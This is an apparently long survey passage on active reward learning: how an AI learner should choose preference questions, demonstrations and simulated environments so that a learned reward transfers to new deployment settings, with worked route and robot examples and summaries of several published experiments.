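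Noise can have the same effect. One unreliable answer may not be enough to change the policy, but five answers to the same question might be. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) describes cases in which the value of repeating an experiment rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Its remedy is to divide the value of k repetitions by k and judge the experiment by the highest average across values of k. The food map avoids this problem because its ratings are exact and the robot starts with no favourite.

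### Whether anyone can know p

The calculation depends on p, which the designer may have to guess. A company that rearranges its warehouse every spring can estimate p from its own records, but a carmaker has much less evidence about a new type of road.

A rough estimate of p may be enough. For any fixed plan, the expected regret changes linearly with p, so a designer who is unsure about p only needs its average. If p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, the average is 0.4, and splitting two ratings is the better plan. Choosing the wrong plan also adds little regret when p is close to the threshold of 1/3, because the expected regrets of the two plans differ by only |3p − 1|/24.

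If the robot splits its ratings between the two maps and the wall never moves, it loses 1/24, or about 0.04. If it uses both on the first map and p is really 1, it loses twice as much, and the loss grows with p beyond that. A designer who suspects that the new map might matter far more than the current one should include that possibility in the average, even if it is unlikely.

A question is also worth more when its answer matters on many of the possible maps. Suppose a total weight of 1 is spread evenly over ten maps. If each map offers a choice between two foods found on no other map, a first rating for any one of those foods is worth about 0.013. If the pear is one of the two options on all ten maps, rating it is worth 0.125. The designer does not need to predict which map will appear if the same trade-off matters on most of them.

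### Expected or worst-case regret

A designer who does not trust any estimate of p could minimize the larger of the two maps' expected regrets. With two ratings, this means using one for each map, which leaves an expected regret of 1/24 on both, whereas using both for one map leaves 1/6 on the other. But the split is the same however unlikely the new map is, so the robot would use half its ratings for a map with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing.

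With only one rating, the worse map has an expected regret of 1/6 whichever food the robot picks. If the robot flips a coin to decide which map to ask about, the expected regret on each map is about 0.10. This is an instance of a general result, cited by Iqbal and Rainforth, that choosing experiments at random can lower the worst loss over several possible uses of the data but cannot lower the average loss.

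Judging plans by their worst case over rewards, as Regan and Boutilier do, favours a different plan. With no ratings, the robot could lose up to 1 on a map. One rating reduces the worst-case loss only to 0.5, because the person might rate the food at exactly 0.5 and the other food could be worth 1 or 0. Two ratings reduce it to 0. If the designer still weights the two maps by 1 and p, spending both ratings on the first map leaves a worst-case loss of p, while splitting them leaves (1 + p)/2. Splitting is now better only when p is above 1, rather than above 1/3. Caution about what the person values therefore favours finishing one decision before starting on the next, even though caution about which map will appear favours spreading the questions.

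*Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) treats expected value of information and maximum regret as alternative criteria for choosing questions. The choice of criterion matters less when one question is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense. His 1951 paper proves that the more informative question allows expected and worst-case losses at least as low as the other's in every decision problem.

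Some evidence supports guarding against changes that the learner's model leaves out. Harikumar (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, tested experiment selection on synthetic and real scientific data. Conventional decision-targeted selection could quickly reach decisions that looked certain but were fragile when hidden factors varied. A criterion that allowed for the worst plausible variation led to more stable decisions. The variation was in the outcomes of scientific experiments, so the result applies to preference questions only by analogy.

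Expected regret is the better default for most systems because it uses whatever the designer knows about future environments. A worst-case limit is easier to justify for a few named environments where a mistake would be intolerable, such as a hospital ward for a delivery robot.

### When the learner can ask later

The prices so far assume that the robot can't ask anything once the wall has moved. Suppose instead that there is a probability a that it will notice the change and get an answer before it has to choose. Waiting has the advantage that the person spends time on the question only if the new map actually appears. If P is the probability of that, and c is the cost of a rating, asking now is better than waiting when

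p > 8c(1 − aP)/(1 − a).

This counts one rating for the new map and assumes that the rating would be worth requesting once the map appears. With c = 0.01 and P = 0.2, the threshold for p is 0.08 if the robot can never ask later. It rises to about 0.14 if the robot has a 50% chance of asking later, and to about 0.66 if the chance is 90%. If the new map is certain to appear, the threshold stays at 0.08, because the person will have to answer the question eventually.

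An answer that arrives late is worth less. If it comes after the robot has used the new map for a fifth of its lifetime, it can improve only the remaining four fifths. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies an extreme case of this delay, in which a system learns nothing about the true reward until a set time and then learns all of it. Until then, the system has to choose actions, some of which may rule out what the person turns out to want.

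In that situation, the robot may do better to postpone the action. If taking the cherry means it can never take the pear, waiting for the person to rate one of them raises the expected return by 0.125, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay itself lowers the return by less than that. Environmental economists call this kind of gain quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and traces the idea to work by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry in 1974. Building a motorway through a forest is a typical case, since the builder can still start next year but can't restore the forest after clearing it.

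Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, show that asking during operation can work even when some mistakes are permanent. They prove that, in their setting, any algorithm that avoids irreparable errors by asking for help also achieves high reward, meaning that its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. A robot with a supervisor on call can therefore put off many questions about later maps until it encounters those maps. A car travelling at speed has no time to ask about its most urgent decisions, so for those decisions *a* is close to zero, and the question's full value counts while the passenger is still answering.

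## Aiming the questions at a known deployment environment

A designer may know the deployment environment but be unable to ask the person about it directly. For example, a company may collect preferences about a simulated robot, because simulated crashes do no damage, and then use the learned reward on a real one. The simulated behaviours are the question set, and the choices the real robot will face are the target set. Most of the query rules described so far take both sets from the same environment.

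### Asking in one place to be right in another

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) divide reward learning into the feedback, which narrows down the possible rewards, and the application, which is what the learned reward will be used for. One of their applications is planning under different dynamics from those behind the feedback. They measure how poorly the feedback suits the application by the smallest worst-case loss the system can guarantee. For planning, this is the minimax regret from earlier, calculated in the new environment.

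In the route example, the minimax regret for the choice between the park and the market fell to zero once the passenger said the park was worth at least 5. The bridge could still be worth anything from 0 to 10. If a tunnel worth 4 opens, the car could lose up to 4 by staying with the bridge and up to 6 by switching to the tunnel, so the minimax regret for this new choice is 4.

The question set does not have to contain the target choice. Suppose the real car will face the two drives in traffic, which differ in speed and clearance by (0.5, −0.7). The simulator can show only pairs of drives that differ by (0.5, 0) or by (0.2, −0.4). Since

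0.3 × (0.5, 0) + 1.75 × (0.2, −0.4) = (0.5, −0.7),

a learner that knows how much the passenger values each simulated difference can calculate the value of the real one. But if every simulated drive has full clearance, no combination of questions can produce the −0.7. The learner can then only guess from its initial beliefs.

*Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation for predictions in general. The learner can collect data only in an accessible region but may need predictions outside it. The paper proves that, under fairly general assumptions, rules that choose data to target those predictions reduce the uncertainty about them to the lowest level that the accessible data allow. If that level is still too high, the designer has to widen the question set.

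### Scoring a question by agreement

Ellis and colleagues designed a query rule that can take the target set into account. The designer first chooses a function f(w, w′) that measures how well two rewards agree about whatever matters in deployment. Ideally, the learner would maximize the agreement between its learned reward and the true one, but it does not know the true one. Ellis and colleagues therefore replace the true reward with a second sample from the learner's own beliefs:

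maximize E[f(w, w′)], with w and w′ drawn independently from P(w | answers).

Averaging over w′ treats each possible reward as the true one, in proportion to its probability. Once all the remaining rewards agree under f, more questions bring no benefit, even if the weights still differ. The choice of f therefore determines which rewards count as equivalent.

Like the standard rules, this one looks only one question ahead. For each possible answer, the learner would have to update its beliefs, draw pairs of rewards and average their agreement. Doing this for every candidate question would be slow, but Bayes' rule simplifies the calculation to

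score(Q) = Σ E[P(q | Q, w) · P(q | Q, w′) · f(w, w′)] / P(q | Q),

where the sum runs over the possible answers q and E is the average over the current beliefs. The learner can draw one set of samples and use it to score every question.

For example, suppose the passenger either likes or dislikes the park and either likes or dislikes the bridge, with all four combinations equally likely. The passenger's answers about the park are always correct, but answers about the bridge are correct only 90% of the time, because heights are hard to judge on a screen. Let f be 1 if two rewards lead to the same route and 0 if they don't. The table gives the expected agreement after each question.

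| Question | Information gain (bits) | Agreement on park or market | Agreement on bridge or tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passenger like the park? | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Does the passenger like the bridge? | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

A rule that targets the current choice selects the question about the park, and so does information gain. If the designer knows that the tunnel is about to open and defines f by the choice between the bridge and the tunnel, the learner asks about the bridge.

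Information gain is a special case of the new rule. Ellis and colleagues obtain it by setting f to log P(w | answers), the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to w after the new answer. This f does not depend on w′, so the terms with w′ cancel and the score becomes the negative expected entropy of the learner's beliefs. This score does not compare behaviour, so it cannot take the deployment environment into account.

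Ellis and colleagues also show that choosing one question at a time achieves at least 63% of the best possible expected improvement if answers never reduce the expected agreement and asking other questions first never makes a question more valuable. The pear and the fig from the previous section violate the second condition, since their ratings are useless separately but useful together. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that the usual scores in active reward learning do not meet these conditions.

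High agreement among the sampled rewards also does not guarantee that they are correct. If the feature list leaves out height, they could all agree on the bridge and be wrong.

### Three measures of agreement

The first measure that Ellis and colleagues use is answer likelihood. It takes a set of test questions and checks how probable one reward makes the answers that the other reward favours:

g(w, w′) = Σ log P(the answer that w′ favours | Q, w), summed over the test questions Q,

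f(w, w′) = g(w, w′) + g(w′, w).

The learner never asks the person the test questions, so these questions can come from the deployment environment. For a reward learned in a simulator, Ellis and colleagues recommend test questions made of trajectories from the real robot.

The second measure uses a method that Balakrishnan and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare how two rewards rank a list of trajectories, and how strongly. Here, the trajectories come from the deployment environment. For each reward, the learner calculates exp(R(A)) for every trajectory A on the list and divides each value by their total, so that the resulting shares add up to one. The distance between the two sets of shares measures the disagreement, and f is the negative of this distance.

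The table shows both measures for the two rewards from the first section, whose weights on speed and clearance are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The trajectories are the two drives available on each road, and β is 1. For both measures, values closer to zero mean better agreement.

| Measure | Empty road | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | −1.03 | −1.81 |
| Distance between rankings | 0.07 | 0.26 |

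The distance between the rankings is almost four times as large in traffic, where the two rewards favour different drives. A learner that takes its trajectories from traffic therefore has more reason to find out which reward is right.

The third measure is EPIC distance (short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021. It works on single moves instead of whole trajectories. The calculation first converts each reward to a standard form that removes potential shaping. It then finds the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a chosen distribution of moves, and turns it into a distance:

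EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they differ only by shaping, an added constant or a positive scale factor. It is about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposite. Ellis and colleagues set f to the negative of this distance.

EPIC can reflect the deployment environment through its distribution of moves, but Ellis and colleagues do not specify which distribution they used. The choice matters because the distribution can include moves that the dynamics make impossible. Wulfe and colleagues later refined EPIC to better account for which moves are likely.

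None of the three measures is regret. Two rewards can differ on many mediocre trajectories and still share the same best one, so a learner that uses these measures may ask more questions than the target decision requires. A designer could instead use regret by setting f to minus the loss from planning with one reward when the other is true. The learner would then have to plan a policy for every sampled reward, which Ellis and colleagues consider the main practical drawback of the maximum regret rule.

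### Three tests of transfer

Ellis and colleagues tested their rule on three tasks, using only simulated answers. They set β so that about 95% of the answers matched the true reward. They compared their rule only with information gain.

| Task | Source of the questions | Target | What the learner has to find | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Trajectories with 15 random features | 10 of the 15 features follow a new distribution | 15 weights | 50 |
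| Feeding a patient | Sawyer robot arm | Jaco robot arm | The right position for the spoon | 100 |
| Writing quality | Comments on a Reddit forum for veterinary questions | Comments on a philosophy forum | Weights on tone, readability and relevance | 50 |

In the synthetic task, every feature followed a standard normal distribution in the source. In the target, ten of them were almost exactly −1 or 1, with equal probability. The answer-likelihood and ranking versions of the rule both did better than information gain on both measures, and each version did best on its own measure.

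This shift is milder than it looks because a feature that is −1 or 1 with equal probability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as in the source. Two trajectories therefore differ by about as much on each feature as before, and no weight becomes much more important. Some of the gain may come from choosing questions by the same measure that Ellis and colleagues used for the evaluation, rather than from knowing the target. They did not report a version that took its trajectories from the source, which could have separated the two effects.

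The feeding task runs in Assistive Gym, a robot simulator. The researchers can ask questions using a Sawyer arm but want a reward for a Jaco arm, made by a different company. The true reward is minus the distance between the end of the arm, which holds the spoon, and an unknown goal position. The researchers drew 20 possible goals. All three versions of the rule outperformed information gain on all three measures.

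*PrefO2O* (2026) also transfers preferences between robot bodies and between tasks. However, it reuses existing sets of labelled comparisons, so it does not address which questions to ask.

In the writing task, the learner could ask about pairs of comments on the same veterinary post and had to learn a reward that also fitted the philosophy forum. This imitates cases where people can easily judge simple texts but find specialist ones hard. The comments were real Reddit comments, but the preferences came from 50 random sets of weights. Both versions tested did better than information gain. After the first few questions, the version based on answer likelihood did better than the one based on rankings, even on the ranking measure. Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be because only one question is chosen at a time.

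In their introduction, Ellis and colleagues claim an improvement of up to 85% over the state of the art in learning rewards that transfer well to new domains. This figure is a best case, given without the task or measure behind it, so it is a poor guide to what a designer should expect.

Ellis and colleagues also did not measure regret. They measured how well the learned reward agreed with the true one in the target domain but did not report the return of policies planned with it, so it is unclear how much better the Jaco arm would have fed the patient. They discuss maximum regret and Information Directed Reward Learning but tested neither. The results therefore do not show whether a decision-targeted rule would have done better or worse in the new domain.

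### Learning everything can waste questions too

The domain changed in all three tests, and information gain did worse than rules that took the target into account. This is evidence against the idea that information gain is safer when the environment is going to change because it does not depend on any particular decision.

In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) describe a model that has to predict a curve only between 0 and 1. A learner that keeps collecting data at points farther and farther away can gain unlimited information about the whole curve and almost none about the part it has to predict. They also found that choosing questions by information gain worked less well as the pool of possible questions grew, because a larger pool contained more obscure examples, and that it could even do worse than choosing at random.

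Instead of information gain, *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) measures how much an answer is expected to reveal about the answer to a random question from the target, an idea it traces to work by MacKay in 1992. The learner needs examples of target questions but no answers to them, which is useful when privacy or commercial secrecy prevents people from labelling the target data. The advantage over information gain was largest when much of the pool was irrelevant to the target.

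These results come from supervised learning, in which a model predicts labels instead of choosing policies. They support the general point that a learner can collect a lot of information and still lack what it needs.

### Several target environments at once

Information Directed Reward Learning picks the question that reveals most about the difference in return between two candidate policies. It could also target a set of environments. Lindner and colleagues show that, with finitely many states and actions and a fixed list of candidate policies, their problem is a special case of a transductive linear bandit, where the learner looks for the best option in one set by asking about options in another. The questions are therefore already mathematically separate from the targets.

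No published version for several environments seems to exist. The following is an illustration of how one could work, with a weight w(e) for the importance of each environment e:

1. The learner draws several reward functions from its current beliefs.
2. In each environment, it plans the best policy for every reward function it has drawn. These policies are the candidates for that environment.
3. It calculates the standard deviation of the difference in return between every two candidates from the same environment, multiplies it by w(e), and selects the pair with the highest result.
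4. It asks the question, from anywhere in the question set, whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about that difference.

The learner compares only candidates from the same environment because it will never have to choose between a route in one city and a route in another.

In this example, the current environment is a choice between the park and market routes, with a weight of 1, and a later environment is a choice between the bridge and the tunnel, with a weight of 0.3. All four routes remain candidates. As before, the standard deviations are 2 for the park, 0.5 for the market and 4 for the bridge, the car's estimate of the tunnel's value is already exact, and each rating has an error of 1.

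| Ratings so far | Weighted uncertainty, park or market | Weighted uncertainty, bridge or tunnel | Next question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.06 | 1.20 | Park |
| Park | 1.02 | 1.20 | Bridge |
| Park and bridge | 1.02 | 0.29 | Park |

The original rule would never ask about the bridge. With the later environment included, the bridge comes second, even though the tunnel has less than a third of the current choice's weight.

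This version undervalues questions that would help in several environments, because it considers one pair of policies at a time. Suppose ten later maps with a weight of 0.1 each all offer the pear, and another map with a weight of 0.2 offers two foods found nowhere else. If the foods are equally uncertain, the learner starts with the single map, even though rating the pear would help with ten maps whose total weight is 1. To account for this, the learner would have to add up the weighted reductions in uncertainty over all the environments before picking a question.

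### The cost of computing

Planning for several environments can be slow. Information Directed Reward Learning took about 40 hours on each corridor task. Ten environments of similar difficulty could need roughly ten times as much computing, although the planning could run in parallel.

The method of Ellis and colleagues avoids planning if the designer already has trajectories from the target, but it has to compare pairs of sampled rewards, about 500,000 pairs for 1,000 samples. For the three measures above, f does not depend on the question, so the learner can calculate f once for each pair and reuse the results for every question it considers.

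The trajectories still have to be relevant. If they show a robot arm moving at random, two rewards may agree on nearly all of them but still disagree about the best way to feed a patient. Collecting near-optimal trajectories may require some of the planning the method was meant to avoid.

### When the target is wrong

A question can remain useful even if the designer predicts the wrong environment. Suppose the designer expects a tunnel and the car asks the passenger to rate the bridge, but the city opens a ferry instead. If the car already has an estimate of how much the passenger values ferries, the bridge rating is as useful as it would have been with the tunnel. But if the city closes the bridge and offers a choice between a tunnel and a road past the viewpoint, the rating is useless.

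For learning from demonstrations, Villin and colleagues prove that the regret under any new dynamics outside the planned set of environments is at most the sum of two terms, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The first term shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second is the error, described earlier, that more demonstrations cannot remove. It is zero if the planned set reveals everything needed for the new dynamics.

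An inaccurate model of the right environment can cause the same problem. If the designer's trajectories for an icy road contain no skids, all the sampled rewards may agree about those trajectories while disagreeing about how bad a skid is. The learner would then stop asking questions because its agreement score is at its maximum, and the score would not reveal the mistake.

Designers can partly check for this before the person becomes unavailable by using the answers collected so far to calculate Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case loss for a few environments other than the expected one. In the route example, the loss was zero for the park and the market but 4 for the bridge and the tunnel, which would justify at least one more question. When the designer does not yet know the application, Lazzati and Metelli suggest treating the reward function itself as the target and measuring the distance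 to the true one. This has the same aim as the parameter-targeted rules, and the same risk of asking about rewards that no later environment will depend on.

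## Choosing the environments in which to ask

When the questions come from a simulator, the designer can change the scenes the person sees. Ellis and colleagues' rule chooses, from a given set of questions, the ones that matter most for a known deployment environment. A learner can also choose the scenes, which helps when the designer knows only a range of environments the system might face.

The environment determines which trade-offs a question can contain. On the empty road, comparing the two available drives reveals nothing about clearance, but adding traffic makes the comparison depend on both weights. Demonstrations depend on the environment even more. A person who walks to the nearest of three goals in a maze reveals where that goal is, and every later attempt reveals the same thing. If someone blocks the path, the person has to walk to another goal, so the learner finds out about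 that one too.

Random changes to the environment would sometimes produce such scenes. A method that chooses environments deliberately must outperform random changes to justify its extra computation.

### Designing a scene for each question

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* describes CRED, the method used in one of the transfer experiments mentioned earlier. CRED builds each question with two nested searches.

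The inner search works within one environment. The learner samples reward weights from its current beliefs, keeps a few that point in very different directions, and plans the best trajectory for each. These trajectories are called "counterfactual" because each is what the robot would do if those weights were the true ones. The learner then calculates the information gain of each pair and keeps the pair with the highest gain.

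The outer search compares environments. A list of parameters θ describes each one, such as the terrain on every square of a map. Trying every θ would take too long, because each trial needs a new set of plans, so CRED uses Bayesian optimization. It fits a statistical model to the environments tried so far. For any θ, the model predicts an information gain μ(θ) and gives the uncertainty of that prediction, σ(θ). The learner next tries the environment with the highest value of

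μ(θ) + κσ(θ),

where a larger κ favours environments unlike those already tried. After a fixed number of trials, the person sees the best pair found, in the environment that produced it.

In the table, the learner has two equally probable sets of weights on speed and clearance, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and β is 5. In the third scene, which is made up, the faster drive has no clearance.

| Scene | Best drive for (1, 0) | Best drive for (0.6, 0.8) | Information gain (bits) |
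|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Traffic | (1, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.9) | 0.42 |
| Denser traffic | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.9) | 0.56 |

CRED would set its question in the denser traffic, because both sets of weights lead to the same drive on the empty road, leaving nothing to compare.

CRED scores questions by information gain, which is a parameter-targeted rule, but it builds them only from trajectories that could be optimal. Like a decision-targeted rule, it therefore never builds a question around the difference between two sets of weights that lead to the same behaviour in every environment in the range. But it doesn't skip differences that affect behaviour only in environments other than the current one.

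The range of θ then acts as the target set. The designer has to choose it carefully because CRED looks for the most revealing environment, however unlikely. If the range includes hurricanes, CRED may use its questions to learn how a drone should fly in one.

### Results on unfamiliar maps

The 2025 paper tested CRED on two navigation tasks, with ten simulated users who had different weights. In the first task, a robot crosses a 15-by-15 grid covered with brick, gravel, sand and grass. The learner trained on one map, and the researchers tested the learned rewards on three others. A map has 225 squares, too many parameters for Bayesian optimization, so a neural network first compressed each map into a shorter list of numbers.

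The second task was delivery by road. The training network had 9 junctions and 12 streets, with invented distances, travel times and slopes. The test used real streets within 500 metres of a chosen point, taken from OpenStreetMap, a public map database. Distances ran from 1 to 5 in training and up to 405 in the test, so the learned weights were tested on distances far outside the range of the questions.

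The table gives the regret on the test maps as a percentage of the best possible return, averaged over the weights that the learner had not ruled out by the end.

| Source of the trajectories | Grid maps | Street maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour, one environment | 4.43 | 0.33 |
| Current policy with some random actions, one environment | 6.32 | 0.62 |
| Current policy with some random actions, designed environments | 4.77 | 3.49 |
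| Best behaviour for sampled weights, one environment | 4.54 | 1.72 |
| CRED (sampled weights, designed environments) | 0.70 | 0.01 |

Compared with the best existing method, CRED cut regret by 84% on the grid maps and 97% on the street maps. The 97% cut was only a third of a percentage point in absolute terms. The street task was easy, and policies already picked the right action about 90% of the time before the first question. Only the differences on the grid maps were statistically significant.

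The third and fourth rows show how each half of CRED performs alone. Neither half beat random trajectories on the grid maps, and both did worse than random on the street maps. The halves probably depend on each other. A new scene helps little if both trajectories are variations on the current policy, and so does sampling different weights if they lead to the same trajectory in that scene.

### Randomly chosen scenes and real users

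*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with choosing environments at random on three simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft in wind of varying strength, carrying coffee across a table with movable objects, and delivering food over streets with changeable surfaces. It measured accuracy by the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values.

CRED reached correlations of 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 on the three tasks. The method that followed the current policy levelled off at about 0.6 and stopped finding informative questions after about eight. The random versions sampled as many environments as CRED examined. CRED did better than all of them except random trajectories in random environments on the street task.

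They then asked 25 people to answer six questions per task.

| Median result | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, table task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, street task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

People found the random trajectories harder to compare, perhaps because they did not have to reach the goal. This weakens the case for the one random version that did well in simulation. However, the gap between 0.97 and 0.75 on the table task was not statistically significant. Tung and colleagues also told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics. The study therefore shows that people can answer CRED's questions consistently, but it does not test whether the method can learn their own preferences.

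The 2026 experiments did not measure regret in held-out environments. The evidence that CRED's rewards transfer still comes from the simulated users of 2025.

### Showing designers where their reward fails

Engineers often write a reward function by hand, watch the robot, and revise the function when something goes wrong. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, try to bring the failures forward, so that the designer sees them before deployment. Their method treats each reward that the designer writes as evidence about the true one. If the designer wrote weights w̃ after looking at scene M, the probability of that choice under true weights w is

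P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β · R_w(ξ)),

where ξ is the trajectory that w̃ produces in M and R_w(ξ) is its return under w. The written reward only has to produce good behaviour in M. Any other w that also approves of ξ remains possible, including one that would make the car behave quite differently elsewhere.

The method then proposes the scene with the highest information gain about w, and the designer writes a reward that works there. He and Dragan tested it on a simulated car that must merge into the left lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. They compared its scenes with random ones and with "difficult" ones, which had the most vehicles and cones close to the car. With simulated designers, regret in held-out scenes fell faster when the method chose the scenes.

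The chosen scenes also tended to be ones where the current reward failed badly, although the method does not search for failures. Scenes on which the remaining rewards disagree are informative, and the current reward is more likely to be wrong in those scenes. In one chosen scene, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with only two other vehicles, a scene that a measure of difficulty would have rated as easy.

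Fourteen robotics experts then designed rewards over four rounds. In deployment, the rewards from the information-gain scenes led to the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the road. A search for broken rules would have missed some of the proposed scenes, in which the car narrowly avoided another vehicle without breaking any rules but the experts still rated its behaviour as bad.

A designer who sees such a failure can also add a feature that was missing from the list, which a person who only compares trajectories can't do. The method then recalculates its estimate of the intended reward from all the reward functions written so far. But the method needs someone who can write a reward function, so it suits engineers better than passengers. He and Dragan also warn that unexpected failures can still occur if deployment differs drastically from the scenes available during development.

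### Choosing the environment with the largest expected loss

Information gain is one way to choose an environment. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use expected regret instead. Their learner watches an expert act, and picks the environment T that attains

max over T of min over π of E[V*(T) − V(π, T)].

Here V(π, T) is the return of policy π in environment T, V*(T) is the highest return possible in T, and E averages over the rewards that the learner still considers possible. The inner minimum is the lowest expected regret the learner can achieve with its current beliefs. The learner asks for a demonstration in the environment where this regret is highest.

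In the route example, after four ratings of the park and none of the bridge, the car's expected regret is about 0.004 for the choice between the park and the market, and about 1.15 for the choice between the bridge and the tunnel. The rule would pick the scene with the tunnel.

This extends a decision-targeted rule from one environment to a set, and it ignores uncertainty that affects no decision in the set. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the highest expected regret falls to zero, planning with the average reward gives an optimal policy in every environment in the set.

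They illustrate the rule with a maze that has three goals and several strips of lava. The learner can add or move obstacles, and it sees two demonstrations in each maze it picks. After three mazes it had found all three goals and nearly all the lava. A learner that saw only the original maze found just the nearest goal. Three mazes with randomly placed obstacles also failed to reveal all the goals, and some random mazes had no path to any goal.

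For larger problems, they tested an approximate version of the rule on a continuous maze and three simulated robots. Each task had 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 different ones for testing, with altered walls, body shapes or gravity. Every method used 50 demonstrations. The table gives the average return in the test environments, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's level.

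| Environments for the demonstrations | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by expected regret | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |

Using several environments helped on every robot, but choosing them by expected regret beat random choice on only two of the four tasks. Averaged over the four, random choice alone provided about 70% of the improvement over a single environment. The differences between the first two rows on Hopper and HalfCheetah are small compared with the variation between runs. A designer who needs to keep the method simple should therefore vary the environments at random before developing a way to choose them.

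In the continuous maze, giving a learner more demonstrations in the original layout improved it little and was a poor substitute for varying the layout. Methods generally needed to learn a reward, but Swimmer was an exception. Two methods that copied the expert's behaviour there scored 110 and 130 in the test environments, well above all the reward-learning methods.

### Measuring what a new environment would reveal

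Expected regret measures how much the learner could lose in an environment, but not how much it would learn from a demonstration there. Villin and colleagues choose environments by how much the learner would learn. Their method also uses demonstrations rather than comparisons. It assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the expert takes better actions more often, with a known degree of randomness.

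A few demonstrations in environment P are enough to estimate the reward weights along a direction v if a slight change in that direction, such as a higher weight on clearance, would greatly change the expert's behaviour there. If the change would have no effect on behaviour, demonstrations in P carry no information about v. The identifiable subspace of P is what remains after removing all the directions that have no effect, which include potential shaping and the rewards of unreachable states, for the reasons given earlier. With several environments, the learner can identify every direction that combines directions from their identifiable subspaces.

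Villin and colleagues then define the information gain of an environment. In its simplest form, it is

gain(P) = max over v of (information from one round in P about v) / (information collected so far about v).

The information gain in CRED measures the expected drop in uncertainty in bits, whereas the gain here is high if P would reveal a lot about something that earlier demonstrations barely covered. For example, suppose the learner has collected 20 units of information about the weight on speed and 1 unit about the weight on clearance. A demonstration on the empty road would add 4 units about speed and none about clearance, while one in traffic would add 2 and 3. Treating the two weights separately, the gain is 4/20 = 0.2 for the empty road and 3/1 = 3 for traffic. After one demonstration in traffic, the gain for traffic falls to 3/4.

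The gain also limits the regret. After enough demonstrations, with high probability,

regret in P ≤ gain(P) × (size of the error in the estimated weights)²,

where the size of the error gives more weight to directions with more information. The environment with the most left to reveal is therefore also the one where the guarantee on regret is weakest. One quantity serves both purposes because a demonstration reveals exactly those parts of the reward that affect behaviour.

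How informative an environment is depends on the true reward, which the learner does not know at first. The method therefore begins with a warm-up phase that uses each available environment in turn. Once its estimate of the reward is reliable, it picks the environment with the highest information gain.

### The two parts of the transfer error

The bound for an environment outside the available set, mentioned earlier, has this form:

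regret in P ≤ c₁ · d⋆d/N + c₂ · g⊥(P) · B².

N is the total number of demonstrations, d is the dimension of the joint identifiable subspace, and d⋆ is a related number that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. B is an upper limit on the size of the true weights. The factors c₁ and c₂ do not grow with the number of available environments, and c₁ also includes logarithmic terms. The bound applies only if the warm-up takes no more than half the budget and the learner does not ask for too many demonstrations at once.

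Only the first part shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. In the second, g⊥(P) measures how strongly the best behaviour in P depends on directions that none of the available environments reveals. For example, if skids are impossible in all of them, demonstrations can't show how bad a skid is. Choosing well among the available environments helps only with the first part, so to reduce the second, the designer has to add a different kind of environment.

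For environments inside the set, only the first part remains. If the learner cycles through the environments, the analysis gives a similar bound with the number of environments in place of d. This is a large disadvantage when 1,000 road layouts differ in only five relevant ways, because most demonstrations repeat what the learner already knows.

### Results under unseen dynamics

In the experiment on small random environments described earlier, Villin and colleagues also compared ways of choosing among the ten available environments. The table gives the worst regret, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations.

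| Method | Ten evenly different environments | Ten with near-duplicates and outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest information gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Highest information gain after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Highest expected regret | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment, learning a reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, copying behaviour | 15.05 | 20.01 |

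When the environments differed evenly, the choice of environment hardly mattered, and the active rule used all ten about equally. In the uneven set, the active rule cut the worst regret by 36% compared with using each environment in turn. It concentrated on the environments that had most in common with the rest and on the most isolated one, which was the only source of some information.

Choosing by expected regret came third with the uneven set and fourth with the even set, where it did slightly worse than taking turns. This may be because it can favour an environment where the learner's expected regret is high even if a demonstration there would teach the learner little.

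Much of reward learning relies on the assumption that a reward transfers better than a policy. In the last two rows, this was true only when the demonstrations came from several environments. With only one environment, copying the expert's behaviour led to less regret than learning a reward and planning with it.

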